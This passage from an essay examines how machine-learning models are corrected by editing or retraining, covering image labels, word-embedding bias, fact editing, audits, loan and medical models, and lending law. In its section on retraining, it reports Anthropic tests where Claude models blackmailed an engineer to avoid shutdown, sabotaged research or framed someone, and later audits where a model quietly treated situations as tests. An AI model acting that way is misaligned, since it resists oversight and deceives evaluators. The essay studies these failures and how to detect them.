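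The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that the block was still in place in May 2023, almost eight years after the incident. According to the Museum of Failure's undated page *Google Photos*, it was still there "nearly a decade later".

These dates seem to support the claim that people stop looking after a quick repair, but Google may instead have improved its classifier and kept the block anyway, because few users need to find gorillas and one repeat of the mistake would be terrible. *The New York Times* attributes the technology companies' continued caution to fear of such a repeat. Nobody outside Google can tell which explanation is right, because the block hides the output that would show whether the classifier still makes the error.

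An override leaves the classifier intact, so Google's own engineers can run it without the block and count its mistakes. The public can't see those mistakes, and Google will miss them only if it chooses not to check.

Some evidence suggests that Google did keep checking. A news report copied on the site ttef.in cites an unnamed person who said that the software in Nest, Google's line of home cameras, mistook some Black people for animals, and that Google hurried to correct it before customers had the product. If the account is accurate, the same type of error arose in a second system, and this time somebody found it early.

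The report also quotes Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident. She supported removing the label, at least for a time. Her position, that a company should stop such an insulting error immediately and look for the cause afterwards, is a sensible reply to the argument. But it defends a temporary block, and this one had no visible end, even though Google announced longer-term work.

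The Amazon and Google cases therefore support different conclusions, and neither isolates the effect of the correction itself. A company might neglect the cause of an error whether or not it edited the model. To test the claim, researchers would have to give comparable teams the same faulty model, let only some teams edit the visible rule, and count the other faults each team found.

### Word vectors that still carry gender

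Better evidence supports the claim that an edit can remove the symptom and leave the cause. It includes a direct measurement by Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who studied word embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. A program learns the vectors from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors also pick up stereotypes. One widely used set completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

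Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) had proposed a measure of this bias and an edit to remove it. The measure is

bias of a word = w · (he − she)

where w, "he" and "she" are the vectors of the three words, scaled to the same length. The result shows how far a word lies towards "he" or "she". For every word that isn't gendered by definition, as "mother" is, the edit sets the word's position along a gender direction to zero. It also places each neutral word at equal distances from the two members of pairs of gendered words.

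In an invented example, each word's vector has only two numbers, and the first is the word's position along the gender direction. "Nurse" is (−0.4, 0.9), "receptionist" is (−0.3, 0.8) and "captain" is (0.4, −0.7). The edit sets the first number of each to zero, so all three words are now neutral by that measure. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", because the second numbers haven't changed.

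Gonen and Goldberg tested whether real vectors behave like this. They also tested a set that Zhao and colleagues (2018) had trained from scratch with an objective that pushed gender information into the last number of each vector, which users could then drop. The comparison covers both an edit and a form of retraining.

In one test, a program sorted the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured before the correction, into two groups by similarity alone. In another, a classifier learned to predict gender from the vectors of 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and was tested on the other 4,000, where guessing would be right half the time. A third test measured the correlation between a word's original bias and the number of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours.

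| Test | Before the edit | After the edit | Ordinary training | Retrained to isolate gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Both corrections sharply reduce the official measure of bias, yet a program can still recover most words' original gender association. It recovered more of these associations from the edited vectors in the sorting test and more from the retrained vectors in the classifier test, so neither method has a clear advantage. In both sets of vectors, male and female first names also still differed in how close they were to career and family words. They differed for arts and science words too, although in the edited set that difference was only just statistically significant.

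The percentages somewhat overstate the stereotyping that remains. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose connection with women is part of their meaning, and a vector that lost it would describe the word less accurately. The tests also don't show whether any later program uses the gender information they detect. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from this information, but they did not train one.

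In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, the edit nearly closed the gap in interview rates, even though some traces of applicants' sex may have survived it. Nothing in that system was learning from biased decisions after the edit. But other people use word vectors to train new models, and a model trained on biased hiring records gains accuracy by using any traces of sex that remain in the vectors.

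### Edits that respond to a name

An edit can also introduce a new shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods for changing facts in language models. These methods resemble the rank-one edit of an image classifier.

In one example, the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the editor wants "English". The edit's key is the activations at "Darrieux", the last word of the name. Because these models process text from left to right, those activations are the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not". The edit therefore acts in both cases, and only the model's later processing can distinguish them. Liu and colleagues suspected that such edits mostly tie "Darrieux" to "English" and give little weight to the words in between.

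They edited 2,000 facts from each of four datasets and tried two kinds of test. The first added "not" to the sentence, after which the new answer should be rare. The second put the new fact into a full statement and asked the model whether it was true. They left out statements that the model had judged true both before and after the edit. The table gives the results for a widely used method called MEMIT on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

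| Dataset | New answer to plain sentence | New answer to negated sentence | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |

The gap between completing a sentence and judging whether it is true was wider on a Qwen model. After MEMIT edits from Multi-Counterfact, the model completed the sentence with the new answer 93.4 per cent of the time but judged only 37.3 per cent of the new statements true.

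The researchers also reversed the experiment by editing the Llama model with negated sentences, such as one stating that Darrieux's mother language is not English. They then asked the model for each fact, such as her mother language. In 81.5 per cent of the Multi-Counterfact cases, it gave the answer that the edit had denied.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets under negation is too strong, because on Wiki-Counterfact the Llama model gave the new answer to negated sentences only 4 to 8 per cent of the time with every method. They also report no figures for how the unedited models handle negation. If an unedited model often completes "is not" with "French", the edit did not cause all of the failure. The true-or-false test result is harder to explain away, because the model completes the sentence with one answer and then labels that answer false.

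In these experiments, researchers added facts to models rather than removing shortcuts, so the results can't show how often an edit like the snow or iPod correction fails. But they do show that an edit can work on the sentence used to make it without changing the model's behavior more widely. Editing the asthma weight in a logistic regression doesn't carry this risk, because the equation uses the weight in only one way.

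### Retraining to the test

Retraining can hide an error in the same way. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this.

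Researchers first generated scenarios similar to the tests and retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and then to about 1 per cent with a training set almost three times as large.

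The correction succeeded on the test, but training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such corrections risky because they "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without substantially reducing misalignment in general. Retraining, too, can therefore hide an error. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero after training on such scenarios, yet in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

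The team made more progress by looking for the cause. It considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, whether training for other skills had generalised badly, or whether safety training had failed to cover this kind of situation. It settled mainly on the third explanation. Nearly all the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while the test had the model acting on its own with software tools. Without suitable examples, the model apparently reverted to patterns from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. In one test, misconduct was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

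Kutasov and colleagues then trained on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. These are quite different from the test, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma. Training on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this material produced test results as good as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and gave the best overall result on an older version of the broad audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, and omitting this step raised the misconduct rate to 19 per cent.

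The broad audit also covers only a limited set of failures, and Anthropic was assessing its own models, so these results don't prove that the better training removed the fault. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. They also defend direct training for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to one trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. That seems right if the fault is narrow, but owners often can't know whether it is until they have looked for its cause.

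Other recent work suggests the problem is common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks by training models to forget selected texts. They found that most of these methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

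But retraining against a measured fault doesn't always fail this way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once, which may have made narrow solutions less rewarding.

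These experiments give little reason to prefer retraining to editing as a protection against hidden errors. The risk comes from judging a correction by the same measure that guided it, which owners can do with either method.

### Rephrased and negated inputs

A useful check for concealment is one that the model would fail if the fault remained in another form. The easiest is to present the same case to the model in a different way. For a language model, this means rewording the question, negating it, or asking for a judgement instead of a completion, as Liu and colleagues did. The owners should also run the same inputs through the uncorrected model, because otherwise they can't tell whether the correction caused a failure.

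The check is different for a model that reads tables. A hospital that has corrected the asthma rule can look at patients whose records indicate asthma in some other way, such as an inhaler prescription with no diagnosis entered. If the model still predicts a suspiciously low risk for these patients, part of the shortcut has survived in other variables.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to test whether they contain particular information. To probe for sex in a hiring model, a team would collect the model's activations for many résumés from applicants whose sex it knows, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest. It would then compare the probe's accuracy with chance and with the accuracy of a probe trained the same way on the uncorrected model. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was in effect a probe of word vectors.

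A probe that fails is only weak evidence of removal, because another probe might succeed. The edited word vectors appeared free of gender bias when measured along the "he" and "she" direction, but a classifier that could use all the numbers in each vector was right 89 per cent of the time. A probe that succeeds doesn't prove that the network still uses the shortcut, because a probe could probably detect asthma from wheezing and other findings even in a perfectly corrected pneumonia network. To learn whether the network uses the information, the team has to change the activations that encode it and see whether the output changes.

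### Counterfactual pairs

A team can test the output directly by changing one detail of an input and comparing the scores. For example, it can change a man's name on a CV to a woman's, or a women's college to a comparable mixed one. Because everything else is the same, any difference in score must come from the change.

The method finds only the rules that somebody thinks to test. In the invented Amazon example, two résumés that differed only in the word "women's" would get identical scores after the edit, but two that differed only in the college listed would still be 0.6 points apart. A team should therefore vary features it hasn't corrected and also compare group averages, which can reveal a gap even when nobody has guessed which feature produces it.

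A pair of test cases can also pass because the correction makes failure impossible. Once an editor has deleted the asthma term from a logistic regression, the same patient gets the same predicted risk with and without asthma. This confirms that the term is gone, but a prediction of 11 per cent is still wrong if the patient's risk at home is 25 per cent. No pair of photographs can make Google's app produce a word that Google has blocked, so the test has to run on the underlying classifier, without the block.

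### Audits by people who did not make the correction

People who make a correction tend to check it with a measure similar to the one they were trying to improve. Both teams that developed corrections for word vectors showed large reductions in bias by the measure their methods targeted. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed that indirect bias could remain, but they did not measure how much survived the edit. Gonen and Goldberg, who had developed neither method, took the published vectors and looked for gender in the distances between words.

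Independent auditors should keep at least some of their tests secret from the people making the correction, so that nobody can train the model to pass them. With the most capable language models, even a secret test may not be enough, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these translations indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its written output.

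AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave did better with the same tool than without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Lindsey argues that auditors will need such methods more as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Shone and Dunlap use a simpler method that suits corrected models particularly well. They compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original to find those whose behaviour has changed. An outside auditor can do this only if the owner has kept the original and will share it.

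## Who may change a rule, and on what grounds

An auditor can measure how a correction changed a model, but that does not settle whether anyone should have been allowed to make it. Some professional model builders prefer never to change a learned rule by hand. They argue that a model is trustworthy because it learns from data. An edit, they say, replaces part of what the model learned with one person's opinion, so the edited model deserves no more trust than the person who edited it.

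### What seven data scientists thought

Wang and colleagues heard both this view and its opposite when they tested their editing program, GAM Changer, with seven data scientists. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. Each spent about an hour with a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, and then talked about editing in their own work.

One finance worker, called P2 in the paper, felt that retraining a model until it learned the expected patterns was more "objective" than changing it by hand. P3, also in finance, saw some uses for editing but worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". P5 and P6 found editing natural because they already revised their models with doctors or business partners.

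Seven people are too few to show how common each view is. The researchers also recruited them through the online forum of a software library for GAMs, so all of them already liked readable models enough to build them. All seven gave the program the highest rating for enjoyment. Even so, P2 and P3 had doubts about editing.

All seven participants had seen models learn patterns that made no sense, and several had to remove them. P5 dropped variables whose curves looked wrong to medical experts. At P7's company, a legal compliance team reviewed the model's behavior and decided which variables to keep. P1 wrote a program that automatically smoothed the curves, forced some of them to only rise or only fall, and removed the effect of missing values. P2 trained several models with different settings, then chose accurate ones that showed the expected trends.

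### Retraining until the result pleases

P2's own method provides a good counterargument to P2. Somebody decided in advance which trends to expect, and P2 passed over accurate models that lacked them. Suppose each setting independently has a one in five chance (an invented figure) of producing the expected trend. Trying ten settings would then give an 89 per cent chance, 1 − 0.8¹⁰, of finding at least one model that shows it. The selected curve would look like something the model learned from the data, even though most settings give a different answer. Drawing the curve by hand would have openly put the same opinion into the model.

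People also make judgements before training starts, when they choose the records, variables, constraints and label. In the pneumonia project, using death in hospital as the label produced the asthma rule without anyone editing the model.

But this reply doesn't justify editing. Even if retraining hides a judgement that nobody has defended, editing only makes that judgement visible, which doesn't make a bad judgement better. P3 could accept the whole reply and still conclude that both practices need tighter control.

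The training records limit what a model's owner can get by retraining it, but not what the owner can get by editing it. Someone could retrain a loan model a hundred times and never get one in which missed payments raise the predicted chance of repayment, because the records contradict that too strongly. Someone editing the model could add that relationship in seconds.

How useful this limit is depends on the labels. A loan model's labels record whether people repaid, which is what the lender wants to know. A pattern that survives every retraining is therefore good evidence about repayment, and an editor needs a strong reason to remove it. The pneumonia model's labels record deaths under hospital care, so the same limit prevents retraining from ever producing the risk estimate the doctor needs for asthmatics. This makes the objectivity argument fairly strong for the loan model and weak for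 the pneumonia model.

When the labels are right, an editor can also accept the limit voluntarily by testing the edit on later cases. P1 reported that removing small bumps and forcing curves to rise or fall had made models more accurate in use. This is one person's recollection, but evidence of this kind would answer P3's worry.

### The low-debt curve

The loan model had learned a curve relating an applicant's debt-to-income ratio to a repayment score. The score rose as the ratio went from 0 to 3 per cent, stayed level up to about 8 per cent, and then fell until 40 per cent. The model therefore rated people with almost no debt as somewhat worse risks than people with a little.

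Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with almost no debt have probably had few loans and may be less likely to repay on time. Two of those five, P3 and P7, still flattened the rise by giving low-debt applicants the same score as those on the level stretch. The researchers' list of suggested tasks included raising that score, which gave the two some encouragement. P1 kept the general shape but smoothed out small bumps, treating them as overfitting. P4 was uncomfortable with raising the score and would have wanted to ask finance experts first.

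P3 wanted the score never to rise with debt, and argued that an applicant's inexperience would still count through other variables, such as the number of open accounts. This partly misunderstands how a GAM works, because flattening the debt curve removes that curve's part of the penalty for inexperience and doesn't move it to the accounts term. If P3 wants inexperience to count through the number of accounts alone, it is better to retrain the model with a constraint on the debt curve, because the accounts term can then take over some of the penalty.

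P7 didn't want a model "to punish people with no debt". No further data could refute this, because it is a policy about how to treat people. But the policy can lead a lender to approve riskier loans than it intends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant's other scores add up to 1.5 in log-odds, and that the edit changes the contribution of very low debt from −0.1 to +0.2 by flattening that part of the curve. The predicted chance of repayment rises from 80 to 85 per cent, so a lender with a cut-off of 82 per cent will now approve the loan. If the original curve was right, the lender will expect about 15 defaults in every 100 such loans but get about 20.

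A lender may reasonably decide to bear that cost. It may also pass the cost on to its other borrowers, who had no say. Either way, it should treat the change as a policy and budget for the extra defaults, because nobody will expect them if it records the edit as fixing an error. P3 and P7 made the same edit, so a reviewer can't tell from the finished curve alone which reason was behind it.

### Edits that make refusals easier to explain

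At work, P3 and P7 had another reason to remove strange patterns. American lenders must tell refused applicants why they were refused, and P7 described applicants who phone and demand an immediate explanation. With a curve like the one for low debt, whoever takes the call may have to explain that the applicant was refused for owing too little.

Once the lender flattens the curve, very low debt no longer counts against an applicant compared with slightly higher debt, so a letter explaining the decision can truthfully leave it out. If the lender kept the curve and only removed that reason from its letters, the letters would be false.

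Retraining can make this distinction less clear. If a lender drops the debt variable and retrains, the number of open accounts may become a proxy for debt, as criminal records did for race in the court example. A letter listing too few accounts as the reason would then describe the equation correctly, but part of the penalty would come from debt, which the letter doesn't mention. An applicant who opened two more accounts because of the letter might gain points without becoming more likely to repay.

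Being hard to explain is also poor evidence that a pattern is wrong. Applicants will probably accept a plausible false reason more readily than an odd true one, so a lender that edits rules to make phone calls with applicants easier will gradually end up with rules that only sound right. A better defence of such edits is that a refusal should give people something sensible to act on, and "borrow more" is bad advice for most of them. This is also a policy choice, with a drawback like the one above.

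### How much worse a missed case is

The medical edits also reflected value judgments, although the people who made them mostly talked about physiology. The sepsis physician, for example, preferred false alarms to missed cases, a preference Wang and colleagues would reverse for prostate cancer screening.

A simple formula separates this preference from the prediction. If M is the harm of missing a case, F is the harm of a false alarm, and p is the patient's risk, then treating does less expected harm than waiting when

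p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If missing a case of sepsis is as bad as 19 false alarms, doctors should treat any child whose risk of sepsis is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. If missing a prostate cancer is only as bad as four false alarms, they should investigate men whose risk is above 1/5, or 20 per cent. Under these invented ratios, a correct prediction of 10 per cent would justify treating the child but not investigating the man.

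The sepsis physician put part of the preference into the curves instead. To explain why the small dips in the temperature curve had to go, the physician imagined a child who died because his reading fell into one of them, and called that outcome "a catastrophe". The worry is understandable, but an edit made for this reason can count the same preference twice, because the cut-off already includes it. Suppose the learned risk in a dip is 2 per cent, the neighbouring readings suggest 6 per cent, and the physician finds both equally believable. The best estimate is then 4 per cent. Expected harm rises in proportion to risk, so the decision needs only this average, which is below the 5 per cent cut-off. If the physician enters 6 per cent to be safe, the hospital will treat the child, which is justified only if a missed case is at least 24 times as bad as a false alarm (0.96 / 0.04), whereas the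 cut-off is based on a ratio of 19.

A hospital might want that, but then it should lower the cut-off, where everyone can see the choice and another hospital can choose differently. A hospital that adopted the edited model would also adopt the first physician's view of false alarms, probably without knowing it.

This suggests a division of authority. People who know fevers should judge whether a dip in the temperature curve is real. But how many healthy children a hospital should treat to catch one more case of sepsis isn't a medical fact. The physician has no special claim to settle it alone, and parents have at least as much at stake.

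### Experts who overrule a formula

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of expert judgement with statistical prediction and found that simple formulas nearly always did at least as well as clinicians. He also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. An equation gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg.

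Later reviews mostly agreed with Meehl. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies. People who can overrule a formula apparently think an exception is justified far more often than it is.

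This is a serious warning to anyone who wants to edit a model, but it applies only in part. A broken leg is a fact about one person that the equation lacks, whereas the pneumonia equation already included asthma, and the doctors objected to the weight it gave that factor. Their claim was about patients with asthma as a group, so other doctors could examine it in advance, which is rarely possible with a hunch about one case.

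The comparisons also score experts and formulas against recorded outcomes. A doctor who rated the pneumonia project's asthmatics as high-risk would have scored worse than the formula, because most of these patients survived with the treatment that such doctors gave them. Such comparisons therefore can't show whether experts are right when they say a model predicts the wrong quantity.

Part of a formula's advantage over experts' case-by-case judgements probably comes from its consistency, and an edited formula is just as consistent as the original. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas beat those judgements even when nobody had fitted the weights to data, provided that people had chosen sensible variables and knew the direction of each one's effect. Experts seem better at naming the direction of an effect than at weighing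 a whole case, and for the asthma edit they mostly need to name a direction. They can still get it wrong for a particular set of records, as the intensive-care clinicians may have done with old age.

An edit should also require stronger evidence than an exception, because a mistaken edit harms more people. A doctor who wrongly overrules the score for one patient harms only that patient, but one who wrongly changes the weight harms everyone with the condition until somebody notices.

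In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to make forecasts, such as students' scores on a standardised test, and let them choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. People were much more willing to use the imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the adjustment the researchers allowed made little difference.

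P6 hoped for something similar from GAM Changer, and expected editing to increase "trust and acceptance" among colleagues. That may well happen, and it would contradict the claim that editing a model loses people's trust. But if people want only a little control, they may come to trust a model because they have edited it, whether or not the edit was good. The refused applicant and the patient sent home don't get this reassurance, because they had no part in the editing.

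### Corrections aimed at a protected group

American law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. Liability for disparate impact can require owners to correct a model, but the ban on disparate treatment restricts how they may do so.

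For almost fifty years, the federal regulation on discrimination in lending covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Under disparate impact, a practice that disproportionately harmed one group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice couldn't reasonably meet as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published in April 2026. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

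The CFPB reasons that the lending act has no wording about effects, unlike the housing act, whose wording the Supreme Court relied on when it accepted disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report, which described courts as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and lower courts that had accepted such claims in lending. The CFPB replied that a report can't override a statute's text and that those courts had barely analysed the act's text.

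A lender's reason for correcting a model now matters as much as the correction. The new commentary still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic if someone designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. P7's edit looks safe under this test because having no debt isn't a protected characteristic. But if a lender flattened the same curve because most low-debt applicants belonged to one ethnic group, someone could challenge the edit as discrimination in that group's favour. It's unclear whether the challenge would succeed, since removing a penalty isn't obviously the same as using a proxy. Retraining with a constraint chosen for the same reason would carry the same risk.

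Pope and Sydnor's method of averaging out race faces a clearer obstacle. Under the commentary, a credit-scoring system may use age as a variable if it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them, but it may not use any other protected characteristic. A lender would need race as a variable to fit the equation, even if it could argue that the finished equation gives everyone the same value for race.

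Lenders may hesitate to check for a problem. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating their applicants' demographics to see whether they were complying with the law. The CFPB declined to add this to the regulation, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed.

The CFPB also makes a legal version of the objectivity argument in the commentary. It writes that credit-scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid disparate treatment, which could arise when staff use their own discretion alongside the score. This is reasonable if "objectively" means that every applicant faces the same formula. An edited formula meets that standard as easily as an unedited one. But meeting it doesn't show whether the formula is fair, and the people who chose the variables also used discretion.

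Disparate impact claims remain possible under other laws. The Supreme Court has recognised them in employment since 1971 and also in housing, so a bank can still face a claim over its mortgage model, though no longer over its car-loan model under the CFPB's reading. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such claims. Venable notes that the CFPB had already shifted to looking for direct evidence of intent, and Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement in August.

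Some states, by contrast, are maintaining or strengthening enforcement. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) describes a bill that California's legislature passed to increase enforcement in lending and housing.

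New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's complaint that the rule requires a lender to prove that no less discriminatory method would have served its purpose, and allows a challenger to rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants. The association argues that a lender's safest response is to make choices with race in mind, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero wrote.

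The CFPB's rule is also being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their suit is the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

A mortgage lender in New Jersey could therefore have to justify both keeping a term that hurts one group and removing it. Its safest edits are those it would make regardless of which groups they affected, such as correcting a dip in the curve that is noise or removing a variable that doesn't measure ability to repay. The trade group's complaint has some force when a term predicts repayment well but hurts one group more than others, because neither editing nor retraining resolves that conflict.

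### What the people affected are owed

Nobody in the video calls that produced the pneumonia and sepsis edits was there as a patient or a parent. Wang and colleagues plan to work with people whom edited models would affect to develop editing guidelines, which would be an improvement. Physicians can speak for patients' medical interests, but they can't answer every question for them. For example, the age edit in the pneumonia model was meant to protect people over 100 from losing care, but it would also send some of them to hospital who might have preferred to stay at home.

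A lender owes a refused applicant the reason that actually lowered the score. If that reason rests on a policy, the policy should be one the lender would state in public, because outsiders can judge a reason even when they can't judge a curve. A lender would readily say that it doesn't penalise people for having no debt, but not that it changed the curve because the calls were awkward.

An edit also changes what the model's owner owes to people the old rule has already affected. When a lender flattens the low-debt curve because it thinks the penalty is unfair, it concedes that some earlier refusals were unfair too. It can run the old applications through the edited model and invite anyone whose result changes to apply again, which takes very little work if the model is readable. A hospital cannot offer this remedy to an asthmatic it sent home last winter, which is a strong reason for doctors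 to read the model before anyone uses it.

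## Records, reproduction and the rules regulators set

A lender that wants to run old applications through a corrected model first has to know which version refused each applicant, what changed afterwards, and why. The word "reproducibility" is often used for three separate demands: rebuilding the same model exactly, checking whether a second team would independently arrive at the same correction, and tracing the reason for the correction. Editing and retraining differ in how well they meet each one.

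### Rebuilding the same model

Anyone with the original model file and a list of the changed values can reproduce the edited model exactly, and can undo the edit just as easily. For the asthma rule, the list has one entry, which changes the weight from −0.85 to +0.99 in the invented figures used earlier.

A retraining script reproduces the same model only from the same records, with the same software and the same random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. The script is therefore not necessarily a better record than a list of changes made by hand. Zhang and colleagues ran one procedure five times and got networks whose accuracy on automobiles varied widely. Readable models can vary too. Wang and colleagues fitted each of their pneumonia and sepsis GAMs to eight random samples of the records and combined the results, so a new seed would give slightly different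 curves.

Fixing the seed removes most of this variation, but often not all of it. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and because of rounding, the order can change the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 is 0, but 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 is 1. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Fixing the seed also gives no reason to prefer the resulting model to one trained with another seed.

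Records can also disappear when patients withdraw consent or hospitals delete old files. The script can then no longer reproduce the model, and only a saved copy can show what risk the model gave a patient last March. Owners should keep every version they have used, whether they correct their models by editing or retraining. An equation or a GAM takes almost no space to store.

### Reaching the same correction independently

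Edits are harder for a second team to reproduce. The seven data scientists who looked at the same low-debt curve disagreed about whether to flatten it, smooth it or leave it alone.

Suppose a hospital separately asks three doctors what share of asthmatics would die if sent home, and they answer 18, 25 and 35 per cent. Their answers imply asthma weights of +0.57, +0.99 and +1.47, which make three different models. But if the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent, all three models admit the asthmatic patient in the example, and that agreement is probably enough for an admission model. If one doctor had said 12 per cent, the patient's admission would depend on which doctor's estimate the hospital used, and the hospital should find out why the doctors differ before it changes the model.

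How easily an edit can be reproduced also depends on the tool. Anyone who applies isotonic regression to the same curve gets the same result, whereas two people dragging scores by eye will rarely match. If the person editing records a constraint such as "risk must not fall between these ages", a second person can check the edit against it.

Retraining does better on this demand only if the second team receives the first team's script. A team that writes its own must decide whether to drop the asthma variable, relabel patients or constrain the weight, and those choices lead to different models, as deleting and refitting did for the kidney equation. Rerunning the first team's script checks the computation but not the choice of correction.

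### Tracing the reason

The reason for a change is easier to trace after an edit than after a refit, because one change usually has one reason. A refit changes every coefficient. If the weight on wheezing moved from +0.30 to −0.04, it did so because someone removed asthma from the equation, and the script may drop that column without a comment explaining why.

The editing program GAM Changer keeps a history modelled on Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code. It saves each edit as a snapshot of the model with a time, a unique identifier and a message. The program drafts the message to describe the change, and the user can add the motive and context. Users can return to any earlier snapshot. They must examine and confirm every edit before saving the model, and the program saves the history with it. P3, the finance worker who feared careless edits, thought this history would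 help with writing documentation for auditors.

The forced review is a limited check because the program requires a confirmation but no reason, and the person who made the edit can also confirm it. Wang and colleagues don't list the editor's name among the fields, though P6 typed a name into the messages, following a company convention. Users can also discard changes, so someone could try ten shapes for a curve and save the one that results in the most loan approvals, and an auditor might never learn about the other nine. Because the program runs in the user's browser, an organisation that wants a record nobody can rewrite has to keep a copy elsewhere.

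Wang and colleagues concede that even with these features, users could overfit a model, add harmful bias or manipulate its predictions on purpose. They want more research on how to audit and regulate editing.

A useful entry for the asthma edit would include who proposed it, who approved it, the old and new weights, and the doctors' reason, which is that the records show deaths only under hospital care. It should also include the source of the 25 per cent figure and the finding that would lead the hospital to withdraw the edit. Change logs seldom include that last item, but a successor deciding whether to keep the edit will need it most.

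### Edits that vanish and overrides that stay

Many owners retrain their models on a schedule as new cases come in. Retraining starts from the records, which don't contain the edit, so the asthma weight returns to somewhere near −0.85. A successful edit even helps bring the shortcut back, because the edited model gets asthmatics admitted, so they still receive fast treatment and survive, and asthma again appears to lower the risk of death in each year's new records.

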